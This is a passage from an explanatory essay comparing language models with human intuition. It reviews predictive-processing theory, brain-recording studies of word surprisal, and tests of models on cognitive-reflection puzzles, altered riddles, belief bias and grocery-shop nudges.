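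The reply works less well for words the model generates itself. A person who expects "Chicago" and hears "Springfield" receives an error signal from outside. When a model samples "Chicago", that token becomes part of its input, and ordinarily nothing contradicts it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to delusion of control, a psychiatric symptom in which a person cannot tell their own actions from outside influences.

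Still, the lack of continued learning matters little for a single quick answer. Someone who blurts out "Chicago" relies on connections formed years earlier and doesn't need to learn anything in the second it takes to reply. The difference becomes important over weeks or years, when the person can improve through practice and the deployed model cannot.

### Predicting text and predicting one's own actions

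In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, the philosopher Andy Clark (2024) objects that brains and language models predict different things for different purposes. A brain predicts what a person will sense, including how that will change if they act. Clark has learned that if he steps on his cat's tail, he will see the cat squirm and may feel a scratch. He also sees his furniture whenever he sees the cat, but by acting on the world he learns that stepping on the tail causes the scratch and that the furniture doesn't cause the cat to appear.

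Clark accepts that language models can learn about the world from text, because texts describe sights, tastes, actions and their results. But he compares a model to someone who has the records of every past experiment and cannot run one. That person could learn a great deal about causes if the records listed what each experimenter had changed, but couldn't run new experiments to correct errors or fill gaps in the records.

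*Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024), which Clark co-wrote, cites experiments with infants as evidence that action is important. Three-month-old babies cannot grasp objects well and do not understand other people's goal-directed actions. After researchers gave them Velcro mittens that let them pick up toys, the babies learned to recognise the same actions performed by an experimenter in similar mittens. This is evidence that acting helps infants to understand action, but not that acting is the only way to learn such things, because babies of that age could not have read about them.

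The two kinds of input also differ in point of view. A brain receives its input from one body, in one place and in order. Kulveit and colleagues liken a model's training to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to other speakers in other years. A listener who heard someone draw a sword and threaten heretics would have to consider whether it was history, a fantasy tale or a video game. Kulveit and colleagues argue that we should expect some false statements from a language model because it learned to predict text with so little context.

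### Active inference and the dispute over passive AI

Many predictive processing theorists also treat action as a way to reduce prediction error. In active inference, Friston and his colleagues' version of the theory, an organism can change its estimate to fit the input or act so that the input fits its prediction. For example, a walker who expects to feel a gate under their hand can make that true by walking up to it and touching it. The brain must temporarily give less weight to signals that the hand is still empty, or it would correct the prediction before the walker moved.

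In predictive theories of the brain, some expectations keep the organism alive. Di Paolo and colleagues give the example of body temperature. The body "expects" to be at about 37°C, and when it gets too cold, it shivers or the person asks for a blanket. *A tale of two densities* describes an organism's predictive model as a control system that keeps the organism within the limits it needs to survive. A language model has no temperature or blood sugar to regulate, so on this version of the theory it lacks the purpose that predictions serve in an organism.

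Giovanni Pezzulo and several colleagues, including Clark and Friston, base an argument about "passive AI" on this difference. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, Pezzulo's group accepts that generative AI systems and living things both use predictive models, but holds that they acquire and use them in fundamentally different ways. Organisms learn by acting on their surroundings for a purpose and predicting what will happen. This gives them a basic understanding and a sense that things matter, and their later knowledge builds on both.

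Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference is mostly one of degree. They count each token a model produces for a user as a tiny action, because people follow a model's plans, publish its text and learn from its explanations. Some of these effects end up in later training data. If a chatbot says Chicago is the capital of Illinois and enough users repeat the mistake online, the pages used to train a later model will match the mistaken prediction better than before.

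This example also shows the limits of the reply. The chatbot changed the text, but it did not choose its answer to make its prediction come true, whereas a person who reaches for a blanket warms up because of a process that regulates temperature. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that language models lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the result, since new generations were arriving only about once a year and were mostly not trained on the effects of earlier models. They and Pezzulo's group largely agree about how the systems of the time worked, but disagree about whether closing the loop would remove the difference.

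Developers have since closed part of this loop. They now often run language models as agents, which send commands to other software and read the results. An agent can run a program, get an error message within seconds and try again, and developers can use the outcomes of such attempts in reinforcement learning. Clark's statement in 2024 that AI systems had no practical ability to intervene in the world no longer holds for these agents. They still have no body to keep alive, a difference Clark said would remain even if the loop were closed.

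The strength of the passive-AI objection depends on the kind of intuition. It is a strong objection to comparing a chatbot's advice with the hunch of a firefighter, who learned by acting. It is a fairly weak objection to comparing the two answers about Illinois, because people also learn such facts mostly from words.

### Can anyone test the theory?

Critics complain that predictive processing is too flexible to test. A theorist who chooses the error's weight after seeing the result can explain different outcomes. If the walker's estimate moves from 10 to 11, the theorist can say that the brain gave the error a weight of 0.25. If it moves to 13, the weight was 0.75, and if it stays at 10, the brain ignored the input as unreliable. Researchers can test the rule only if they work out the weight in advance, for example by blurring the image by a known amount.

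Another difficulty is that people seek out uncertainty, which seems odd for organisms that are supposed to reduce it. Di Paolo and colleagues reply that people also respond to how fast their errors shrink. A Sudoku fan enjoys a puzzle that is neither trivial nor hopeless because it lets them resolve errors faster than expected. This reply could lead to good experiments on which puzzles people choose, and it shows how theorists can extend the account to behaviour that first looked like a problem for it.

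Some researchers have tried to specify what evidence would count against predictive processing. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025) lists possible findings, such as sensory regions responding no differently when an expectation is violated, or disturbances in higher regions having no effect on error responses in lower ones. *Predictive coding in psychopathology* (2026) adds that the theory becomes less convincing if supposed error signals are not reliably related to how people change their behaviour, or if simpler models consistently explain the same data better. These criteria mostly concern particular proposals about brain signals, so the general idea that the brain draws inferences under uncertainty could survive the failure of several of those proposals. Wiese and Metzinger acknowledge that theorists do not yet agree on a strict definition of predictive processing, and that the framework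 does not directly describe neurons.

Finding that a language model fits active inference may not tell us much about whether it resembles a person in particular, because the theory is so broad. Active inference derives from Friston's free-energy principle, which is meant to cover any self-organising system that keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings. Wiese and Metzinger illustrate the principle with a fish that stays in water. Kulveit and colleagues say that active inference could in principle apply to a very broad range of systems, including artificial ones. More specific predictions, such as how strongly the brain responds to an unexpected word, are better evidence because they could turn out to be false.

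### What the theory would support if it were true

Even if the brain does learn mainly from prediction errors, that would show only that people and language models share a broad kind of learning signal, which much simpler systems can share too. For example, a table could list how often each word follows the word before it in a large collection of text. Those frequencies give the lowest average surprisal that such a table can reach on that text. After "The capital of Illinois is", the table's prediction would depend only on the word "is" and would probably be a word such as "a" or "the", so the table has no more intuition about Illinois than a printed list does.

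Predictive processing also does not distinguish intuition from other kinds of thinking. Wiese and Metzinger present reducing prediction error as a principle that all brain processing follows. That would include a person's immediate thought of Chicago, the slower effort to remember a geography lesson, and the control of their breathing while they think. If learning from prediction errors were enough to make a model's output an intuition, the same reasoning would also make it a deliberation.

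The comparison does not depend on predictive processing being right. Even if the theory is wrong, a model's immediate answers might succeed and fail on the same questions as people's. A brain and a language model could also both learn by prediction and still make quite different mistakes.

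## Does the brain predict words the way a language model does?

Researchers can give people and a language model the same text and check whether the words people find unexpected are the ones to which the model assigns low probability. In a typical study, volunteers read or listen to a story while experimenters record their reading speed or brain activity. A language model then processes the same story, and the experimenters test whether the probability it assigns to each word is related to the volunteers' responses.

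### Surprisal, reading times and the N400

The simplest number to compare is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. Researchers in this field usually use base 2, which gives surprisal in bits. Each extra bit means the word was half as likely. In the Illinois example, Springfield has a surprisal of 0.5 bits, Chicago about 1.9 and Peoria about 4.8.

Surprisal theory holds that the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal. If each bit added 4 milliseconds to reading time (an invented figure), a reader would spend about 6 milliseconds longer on "Chicago" than on "Springfield". *Neurobehavioral Correlates of Surprisal in Language Comprehension* credits the theory to Hale and Levy, and reports that surprisal from language models does much to explain reading times. Rare words tend to be long as well as surprising, so researchers have to separate the effects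 of frequency, length and surprisal. *Understanding language-elicited EEG data by predicting it from a fine-tuned language model* (2019) describes one way to do this by entering surprisal into a regression alongside each word's frequency, length and position, and testing whether it still improves the fit.

A second measure is the N400, a negative wave in brain recordings from electrodes on the scalp (EEG). It peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins and is larger for unexpected words, such as "gravel" in "She takes her coffee with milk and gravel".

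Researchers used to estimate how expected a word was by asking people to complete a sentence and counting their answers. According to *So Cloze yet so Far* (2021), the statistics of text predict the size of the N400 better than these human judgements do. This may be partly because the surveys are too small to measure low probabilities. If 30 people complete a sentence, there is a 74% chance that none of them will produce a word with a probability of 1 in 100, and a 97% chance for a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Both words would usually score zero in the survey, but a language model can give them different probabilities.

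In one of the more detailed tests, reported in *The predictive brain*, Kölbl, Tziridis and colleagues (2026) used EEG and MEG to record the brain activity of 29 people as they listened to an audiobook. MEG measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The preprint by Kölbl, Tziridis and colleagues (2025) describes the procedure for one of the language models, BERT. The listeners heard about 50 minutes of a German science fiction novel. The researchers hid each noun in the text from BERT and recorded the probability it gave the missing word. BERT gave 194 nouns a probability above 0.5 and 1,182 a probability below it.

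The researchers compared the 194 predictable nouns with an equal number drawn at random from the rest. The predictable nouns produced a weaker EEG response between 300 and 450 milliseconds after the word began, as research on the N400 would suggest. With two other random draws, the EEG difference was significant for one but not the other (p = 0.11). The MEG differences were more consistent.

Kölbl and colleagues then sorted all the nouns into ten groups, from least to most predictable, and averaged the brain response within each. The model's scores accounted for 79% of the variation between groups in EEG and 75% in MEG. These figures are high, but averaging over about 137 nouns and 29 listeners in each group removes most of the noise. The scores would be much less accurate at predicting one listener's response to one word.

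BERT is also an odd choice for a study of prediction, because it uses the words on both sides of a gap. In "The capital of Illinois is ___, where Abraham Lincoln practised law", BERT can use the clue about Lincoln, which a listener would not yet have heard at the gap. The 2026 version adds two LLaMA models, which predict each token only from earlier tokens, and reports the same overall pattern.

Another problem with the BERT scores is that the researchers averaged the probabilities of a word's pieces. A word in two pieces with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 gets a score of 0.5, but a language model generating the word piece by piece would give it a probability of 0.09, the product of the two. Some nouns may therefore have been scored as more predictable than they were.

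*Distinct social-linguistic processing between humans and large audio-language models* (2025) found that surprisal from a speech model called Qwen2-Audio predicted listeners' N400 responses but not the P600, a later brain response. Some researchers consider the P600 a better measure of surprisal, because mere association between words can shrink the N400. For example, "Chicago" might produce only a small N400 after "The capital of Illinois is", even in someone who knows that the sentence is false.

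### What a brain score measures

Surprisal reduces a model's whole prediction to one number per word. Other researchers use the long lists of numbers inside the model. They run the model on the text that a volunteer heard, take the list x₁ to xₙ for each word, and use part of the recordings to find the weights that best turn those numbers into brain activity at one location:

predicted activity = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

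They then predict the activity in recordings they had set aside. The correlation between the predicted and actual activity is called the brain-encoding score, or brain score. A high score means that the model's numbers carry information about the brain's activity, but it doesn't show that the brain computes anything like them. Similarly, the number of open umbrellas on a street predicts how wet the pavement is, although neither causes the other.

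Martin Schrimpf and colleagues used this method in an influential 2021 comparison of 43 language models. In some sets of recordings, the best models predicted nearly all of the variation that was not noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, but skill at other language tasks was not related to brain scores. Schrimpf and his colleagues took this as evidence that prediction shapes the brain's language system too.

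In 2022, Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth suggested that language models may instead match the brain because both represent language well. A network that learns to predict words has to pick up many features of language, including grammar, topic and word meaning. A brain needs those features to understand speech, whether or not it predicts the next word. Antonello and Huth found that skill at predicting future words could explain which representations fit the brain, but that another property could explain it better. Within a single model, the representations that best predicted future words fit the brain worse than others did.

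Their argument makes a high brain score weaker evidence that the brain and the model share a goal. Even if they are right, the brain could still represent general features and use them to predict.

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, mention several other findings that make high scores hard to interpret. Some studies obtained high scores from untrained networks. In others, shuffling the words of each sentence lowered the scores only modestly. One analysis attributed most of what the models explained to the meanings of individual words and the rate at which they arrived. If scrambled text does nearly as well as real sentences, much of the match cannot depend on understanding how the words fit together.

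A regression with thousands of inputs might also succeed by finding an obscure combination of numbers that plays little part in the model's processing. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) tested this possibility by breaking the models' internal activity into a hierarchy of features and adding surprisal as a separate one. The match with the brain relied on the models' main, general features rather than idiosyncratic ones. This makes the similarity less likely to be an accident of the method, and it fits Antonello and Huth's explanation that general features account for most of the match.

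### Looking for a prediction before the word

Another weakness of the N400 as evidence for prediction is that it comes after the word. A small response to "Springfield" might mean that the brain had predicted the word, or that the word was easy to fit into the sentence once it arrived. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have looked for traces of a word in brain activity before the listener hears it.

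Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported such traces in 2022. They recorded brain activity from electrodes placed directly on the surface of people's brains while those people listened to a spoken story. The researchers then used the list of numbers that represents each word to predict brain activity from before the word began. Their predictions were better than chance as early as two seconds ahead, and better still when the word was easy to predict from its context. This looked like direct evidence that the brain activates a word in advance.

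Inés Schönmann and three colleagues found a simpler explanation, which Antonello (2026), in *Language Models*, calls the "mirage" pathway. Neighbouring words carry information about each other. If a listener hears "Springfield", there is a good chance that "Illinois" came shortly before. So the numbers for "Springfield" can help predict the brain's response to "Illinois", even if the listener wasn't thinking of Springfield at the time.

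To test this, Schönmann's group first reproduced the main effect in two sets of MEG recordings. They then replaced the brain activity with the numbers for the words the listener was hearing at each moment. These numbers don't come from the brain, so they cannot contain its predictions. The same pattern appeared anyway. Upcoming words "predicted" earlier ones, and did so better when the upcoming words were predictable. Even giving each word in the vocabulary a random list of numbers produced some of the effect.

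Researchers can try to remove this effect by subtracting from each word's numbers the part that can be predicted from the previous word. This worked when Schönmann's group compared words with words, but the corrected numbers could still be used to predict the sound of the speech before the word began. Because the brain responds strongly to sound, the correction cannot rule out that the effect in brain recordings is an artifact. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) also concluded that this kind of early signal does not show that the brain has activated the word.

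The objection may also apply to the early activity in the audiobook study. Predictable and unpredictable nouns follow different words, so brain activity before the noun may differ because of the words just heard. The two instruments also gave different results. EEG showed stronger activity before predictable nouns in some language areas, while MEG tended to show stronger activity before unpredictable ones in areas involved in sensation and movement.

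*Specific lexico-semantic predictions are associated with unique spatial and temporal patterns* (2018) provides better evidence for advance prediction because it controlled the earlier words. It used 120 pairs of Mandarin sentences. The two sentences in a pair led strongly to the same last word, such as "baby", but in all but five pairs they had no content words in common. MEG recordings showed a pattern of activity specific to the expected word about 100 milliseconds after the context had made that word clear. With so little overlap between the sentences, shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain the pattern.

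So the brain can predict a particular word, at least when the context almost dictates it. Such contexts are uncommon in natural speech. In the audiobook, only 14% of nouns scored above 0.5, even though BERT also used the words that came after them. A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position, even when many words could plausibly come next, and the Mandarin experiment is no evidence that the brain does the same.

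### Better predictors can fit people worse

If readers predicted words as a language model does, a model that predicted text better should also predict their reading times better. Early studies consistently found this. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler then reported in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) that, among large models, those that predicted text better predicted reading times worse. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extended the finding to fMRI, a brain-scanning method that tracks changes in blood oxygen.

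The amount of training appears to explain much of the reversal. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) compared models of different sizes at different points in training. For most models of modern size, surprisal fit reading times best after about two billion tokens. With further training, the models predicted text better but predicted reading times worse. A trillion tokens, a modest amount for a large model today, is 500 times the amount that gave the best fit.

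A model with that much training may predict words that most readers don't expect. One example is the last word of "Before Springfield, the capital of Illinois was Vandalia." This fact probably appears many times in a large model's training data, so the model may give "Vandalia" a high probability, while most readers will not expect it and may slow down. Later work by Oh and others supports this kind of explanation, since it found that word frequency accounts for the poorer fit of larger models.

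Memory may be another reason. A language model has access to every earlier word in a passage, while a reader forgets some of them. Researchers working with English and Japanese text found that limiting models' context made them underestimate reading times less. GPT-2 also fails to predict how much readers slow down at the main verb of a deeply nested sentence, such as "The mayor whom the reporter whom the editor hired criticised resigned."

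This doesn't directly contradict Schrimpf's result, because his group measured how well a model's internal numbers predicted brain activity, while Oh and Schuler measured how well its final probabilities predicted reading times. Those probabilities are the model's next-token output, so the reading-time result is more relevant to the comparison with intuition. It suggests that people's expectations resemble those of a moderately good predictor with a limited memory.

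### Phrases

Spoken sentences come in groups of words, which linguists call constituents. "The capital of Illinois" is one, and it contains a smaller one, "of Illinois". Jiajie Zou, David Poeppel and Nai Ding asked in a 2026 paper in *Nature Neuroscience* whether these groups limit what a listener predicts. According to the Ernst Strüngmann Institute in Frankfurt (ESI, 2026), they reasoned that because working memory is small, predicting every word as accurately as possible would take a lot of effort. Grouping words into constituents would reduce that effort, and predictions should then be more accurate within a constituent than across its boundary. Experiments on brain activity and behaviour supported this.

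For example, a listener who hears "The capital of" can expect a place name. After "The capital of Illinois", the phrase may be complete, and the next word could be "is", "has", "lies" or many others. A language model's predictions also get less certain there. So a drop in people's accuracy across phrase boundaries counts against a match with a language model only if it is larger than the model's own drop.

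Zou, Poeppel and Ding's explanation still describes a different kind of system from a language model. According to ESI, the brain balances the accuracy of its predictions against the effort they take. Base training penalises a language model only for inaccurate predictions, and the model runs the same sequence of calculations at a phrase boundary as in the middle of a phrase. A language model may represent phrases internally because doing so helps it predict, but its training doesn't reward it for saving effort at the boundaries between them.

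Phrase structure and word probability may both help explain how the brain responds to language. In *Lexical surprisal shapes the time course of syntactic structure building*, Slaats, Meyer and Martin (2024) recorded 24 Dutch speakers with MEG to study how the two interact. Earlier work had shown that both affect the same slow brain rhythm, below four cycles per second. Slaats and her colleagues explore the idea that listeners use word probability to build sentence structure. On that view, prediction is one of the tools listeners use to understand a sentence.

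The brain's sensitivity to word statistics does not depend entirely on sentence structure. In *Lexical Frequency and Sentence Context Influence the Brain’s Response to Single Words*, surprisal predicted MEG responses in both intact and scrambled sentences, even after accounting for each word's frequency and length. The effect peaked at about 400 milliseconds.

### Who did what to whom

"The director brought the equipment to the cameraman" and "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" use the same words but describe different events. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) treat working out who does what in a sentence as a kind of understanding tightly linked to language, unlike many of the abilities that critics say models lack.

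Fodor and his co-authors tested whether brains and language models represent such differences in the same way. They wrote 108 sentences in six sets. Sentences in a set shared most of their words, but some added or replaced a part and others swapped the roles. Thirty people read each sentence four times in an fMRI scanner.

The researchers compared patterns of similarity because they could not compare brain activity with a model's numbers directly. For each pair of sentences, they calculated how similar the two brain responses were and how similar the model's two representations were. The correlation between these two measures is positive if pairs with similar brain responses also tend to have similar representations in the model, and negative if they tend to have dissimilar ones.

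Across all 5,778 pairs, every approach had a positive correlation with the brain. This was an easy test, because most pairs were about different things and the words alone could separate them. The 918 pairs from within the same set were harder. For those pairs, the researchers compared each approach with activity in the brain's language areas and with the ratings of 502 other people, who judged how similar the sentences were in meaning:

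| Approach | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Five transformer models, averaged | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the relations between words | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word meanings sorted by role in the sentence | 0.070 | 0.698 |

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, matched both the brain and the raters better than the method that ignored word order. Both methods that explicitly represent sentence structure matched the brain better than the transformers did. Only the method that sorts word meanings by role also matched the raters better, while the graph method matched them worse than the transformers did. The transformers' main problem was the swapped sentences, which they scored as more similar than the brain data or the human ratings did.

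All the brain correlations for these harder pairs were small, and the highest was only 0.070. The correlation between people's own ratings and brain activity was close to zero, which surprised Fodor and colleagues. If human judgements of meaning don't match the brain patterns, a model's failure to match those patterns is weak evidence that it misses the meaning.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 to rate the same pairs. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any approach in the table. The last method in the table also used GPT-4 to identify each word's role. GPT-4 can evidently tell who did what to whom, but the study found that the internal summaries of the transformers it tested do not arrange sentences as the brain does.

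GPT-4's answers closely resembled human judgements, which supports a similarity in function between its output and human intuition. The match between transformers and brains was weak, so it doesn't support a similarity in mechanism. The study shows how a system can function like human intuition without sharing its mechanism.

### From hearing a word to judging

Apart from the similarity ratings, all these measurements are of people reading or listening, whereas an intuition is a judgement. When someone hears "The capital of Illinois is Chicago", their brain responds to the last word within half a second, but nobody has asked them for an answer and they may not form one. Even if a model's surprisal matched that response perfectly, this wouldn't show that the model's answers arise the way human intuitions do.

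The argument also assumes that the same process that makes people expect a word while listening also brings an answer to mind when someone asks them a question. This is plausible for simple facts, because a question such as "What is the capital of Illinois?" is close to an unfinished sentence. But the fill-in tests give some reason for doubt. People who complete a sentence have to produce a word, as they do when they answer a question. The statistics of text predict the N400 better than the words people produce do, so the brain's response to a word and a person's choice of a word are at least partly different.

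Researchers could test the premise with existing methods by recording people's brain responses to true and false statements about state capitals, then asking the same people on another day to name the capitals under time pressure. If people whose brains responded weakly to "Chicago" as the capital of Illinois were also more likely to blurt it out, even among those who knew the right answer, then what people expect to hear would have some connection with their intuitive answers.

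The premise is harder to defend for judgements that do not produce a word. A firefighter who senses that a floor is about to give way is responding to heat, sound and the behaviour of the fire, and surprisal in an audiobook has little bearing on that. An N400 also does not measure whether anything feels right or wrong to the listener, which is what makes an intuition a gut feeling.

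## Do language models make the mistakes people make when they answer fast?

In the bat-and-ball problem, the two items cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so:

x + (x + 1) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents. The tempting answer, 10 cents, comes from subtracting $1 from $1.10. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20, so anyone who adds the two prices will notice the mistake.

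The problem comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that psychologists use to see how often people act on a first answer without checking it. According to *Illusions of reflection* (2025), a valid puzzle needs a wrong answer that comes to mind easily and a single right answer that people can reach by reflecting. Someone who says 10 cents has probably taken the shortcut, while someone who says 37 cents has made some other mistake. The puzzle only roughly separates fast answers from careful ones, because people who say 5 cents often thought of it straight away.

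If a language model's unreasoned answers fail in the way people's first thoughts do, its usual mistake should be 10 cents and not 37.

### Ten OpenAI models and 455 people

Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski tested this in 2023 on ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. The famous puzzles were probably in the models' training data, so the researchers used 150 new ones. Fifty were price puzzles like the bat and ball. Fifty were about rates, such as how long five machines take to make five widgets if two machines make two in two minutes. The answer is two minutes, but people are tempted to say five. The last fifty were about growth, such as when a cave is half full if a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills it in 60 days. The answer is 59 days, but people are tempted to say 30.

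The researchers gave the same puzzles to 455 people and sorted all the answers into three groups:

| Who answered | Correct | Tempting mistake | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The earliest models mostly gave answers that no person would give, such as "a lot". As the models grew, they began to give answers that fit the questions, but most of these were the mistakes that people are tempted to make. GPT-3-davinci-003, the most capable model before ChatGPT, made these mistakes more often than people did, while ChatGPT made almost none.

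Most of the ChatGPT answers included written steps, so they are weak evidence about output produced without reasoning. The researchers therefore ran the puzzles again and told the models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote no steps, and its accuracy hardly changed. ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell by about seven percentage points to 88%, and the share of its answers that made the tempting mistake rose from zero to 10%.

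This second run is the better test of the comparison with intuition, because the model gives an answer such as "59 days" in only a few tokens, without reasoning first. ChatGPT-4 was still right more than twice as often as people were.

The researchers found a similar pattern with 50 "semantic illusions", questions that contain a false assumption. One might ask which lake borders Chicago, the capital of Illinois. The tempting answer, "Lake Michigan", misses the mistake about the capital. They counted a model as fooled only if it showed, in a new conversation, that it knew the relevant fact. GPT-3-davinci-003 was fooled 72% of the time, and people gave the tempting answer 64% of the time. ChatGPT-3.5 spotted the false assumption in 74% of the questions and ChatGPT-4 in 88%.

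Hagendorff and his colleagues argued that the older models' tempting mistakes must have come from a process like System 1, because the models had no internal mechanism for System 2. That argument depends on how the models are built, so it would apply equally to a right answer or a nonsensical one. The mistakes themselves show only that the models and people got the same puzzles wrong in the same way.

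### Why the mistakes disappeared

A bigger network might be able to do more of the calculation in a single forward pass. But size probably doesn't explain the improvement in ChatGPT-3.5, because OpenAI made that model by further training GPT-3-davinci-003.

The older model also seems to have been capable of better quick answers. When the researchers put 30 solved price puzzles into its input before a new one, its accuracy on price puzzles rose from 0% to 78%. Seven solved growth puzzles raised its accuracy on growth puzzles from 12% to 92%. The researchers hadn't changed the network's parameters, so it could already produce the right answers once its input contained suitable examples.

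However, a single method solves every puzzle of a given kind. For the price puzzles, you subtract the stated difference from the total and halve the result. A model can learn such a method from examples, and ChatGPT's training data may have included enough similar puzzles. Post-training may have helped too, since OpenAI had expanded its training on human preferences for ChatGPT, but the company published too little about that training to confirm this. Familiarity is a weaker explanation for the semantic illusions, which have no common method.

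Even if familiarity is the whole explanation, it doesn't count against the comparison with intuition. Herbert Simon described intuition as recognition, and a person who has seen the bat-and-ball problem many times will say "5 cents" at once. Recognition can mislead when a new problem only looks familiar.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested for this danger by removing the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one original, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to solve, because Monday is three days after Friday.

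The researchers gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with extended reasoning turned off. They also tested 100 people, who had no time limit:

| Who answered | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| People | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles than on the originals. The drop was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 91% of the original and altered riddles combined right. Of the models' errors on the altered riddles, 90.8% came from answering as if the riddle still had its trick.

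Memory appears to play a large part in this. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to answer the altered version correctly.

These results are strong evidence that familiarity shapes the models' quick answers, but weaker evidence that the models differ from people. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, while the models had memorised many of the riddles. A person who had read thousands of riddles might also quickly answer "the horse". People also tend to take questions literally, which gives the right answer to an altered riddle even if they don't notice that the trick is gone.

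### Believable conclusions

We can also compare language models with people on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Evans and his colleagues found this bias in people. For example, someone might accept this argument because its conclusion is true: all state capitals are cities, and some cities are in Illinois, so some state capitals are in Illinois. The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, which becomes obvious if we replace "Illinois" with "Canada" and keep the same form.

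For *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote new arguments and gave them to people and five language models. They compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the possible answers, so the models could not write out any reasoning. People and models were both more accurate when logic and belief agreed, and both tended to accept arguments with believable conclusions, valid or not. Validity affected the answers of people and three of the models more when the conclusion was unbelievable.

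The individual arguments that people often got wrong tended to be ones that models also got wrong, even among arguments of the same type. Models also tended to be less confident about arguments that took people longer to judge. The researchers measured confidence as the difference between the log probabilities of a model's top two answers.

The resemblance was weaker in the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle with four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7. The task is to choose the cards that could disprove the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is D and 7, because a 7 with a D behind it would break the rule. People tend to choose D and 3, the cards that the rule mentions. The models were right more often than people and made this mistake less often, but they were more likely to choose an irrelevant card like F. The pattern of the models' errors depended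 partly on how the researchers scored the probabilities.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites two later studies that found belief bias in other settings. In one, models choosing among several conclusions favoured the plausible ones, whether or not they followed from the premises. The other found similar effects in more types of argument.

The bias is much smaller in some newer models. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 arguments. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was below 2 points in the strongest models and reached 46.9 points in one of the weaker ones.

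These figures measure belief bias imprecisely, because half the arguments used made-up words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and Poddar and colleagues grouped the conclusions of these arguments with the unbelievable ones. Suppose a model tends to reject any argument it cannot relate to the world. It will be right about the invalid nonsense arguments, which count as cases where logic and belief agree, and wrong about the valid ones, which count as cases where they conflict. The model will then appear to have a belief bias on arguments that nobody has beliefs about.

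Writing out reasoning steps doesn't reliably remove the bias toward believable answers. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) instructed models to examine each premise and ignore whether the statements were plausible. The models still often produced reasoning that looked logical but defended the believable answer. So a model can give a biased answer even when it doesn't answer quickly.

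### Shopping with reasoning off and on

Puzzles and syllogisms are unusual tasks, so we should also check whether a similar pattern appears in everyday choices. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 AI agents to a simulated online grocery shop. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Half the agents had reasoning turned off, and the other half had it set to high. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories.

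Some agents saw a neutral shop. Others saw a shop with a "nudge", a small change in how it presented the options. In one version, the shop had already selected one of the two products. In another, a label said that one product had the highest customer satisfaction. The table shows how often agents chose the promoted product:

| Version of the shop | Reasoning off | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
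| One product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| One product with the highest satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Halimeh and colleagues had predicted both changes from dual-process theory. People usually keep a preselected option without thinking, so more reasoning should weaken its effect. More reasoning should also strengthen the effect of information about other customers, which influences shoppers only if they consider it.

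The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, down from 84% and close to chance. GPT-5.4-mini chose the product with the satisfied customers 99% of the time, up from 91%.

The study shows that reasoning changes what influences an agent, but it is less clear that the agents made mistakes. They were told to buy what they preferred for a meal with friends, and were given no reason to reject a product that was already selected. Choosing the product that satisfied the most customers is sensible. The agents with reasoning turned off also had to browse the shop, pick six items and confirm the order, so their purchases were not single quick answers like "10 cents".

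### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

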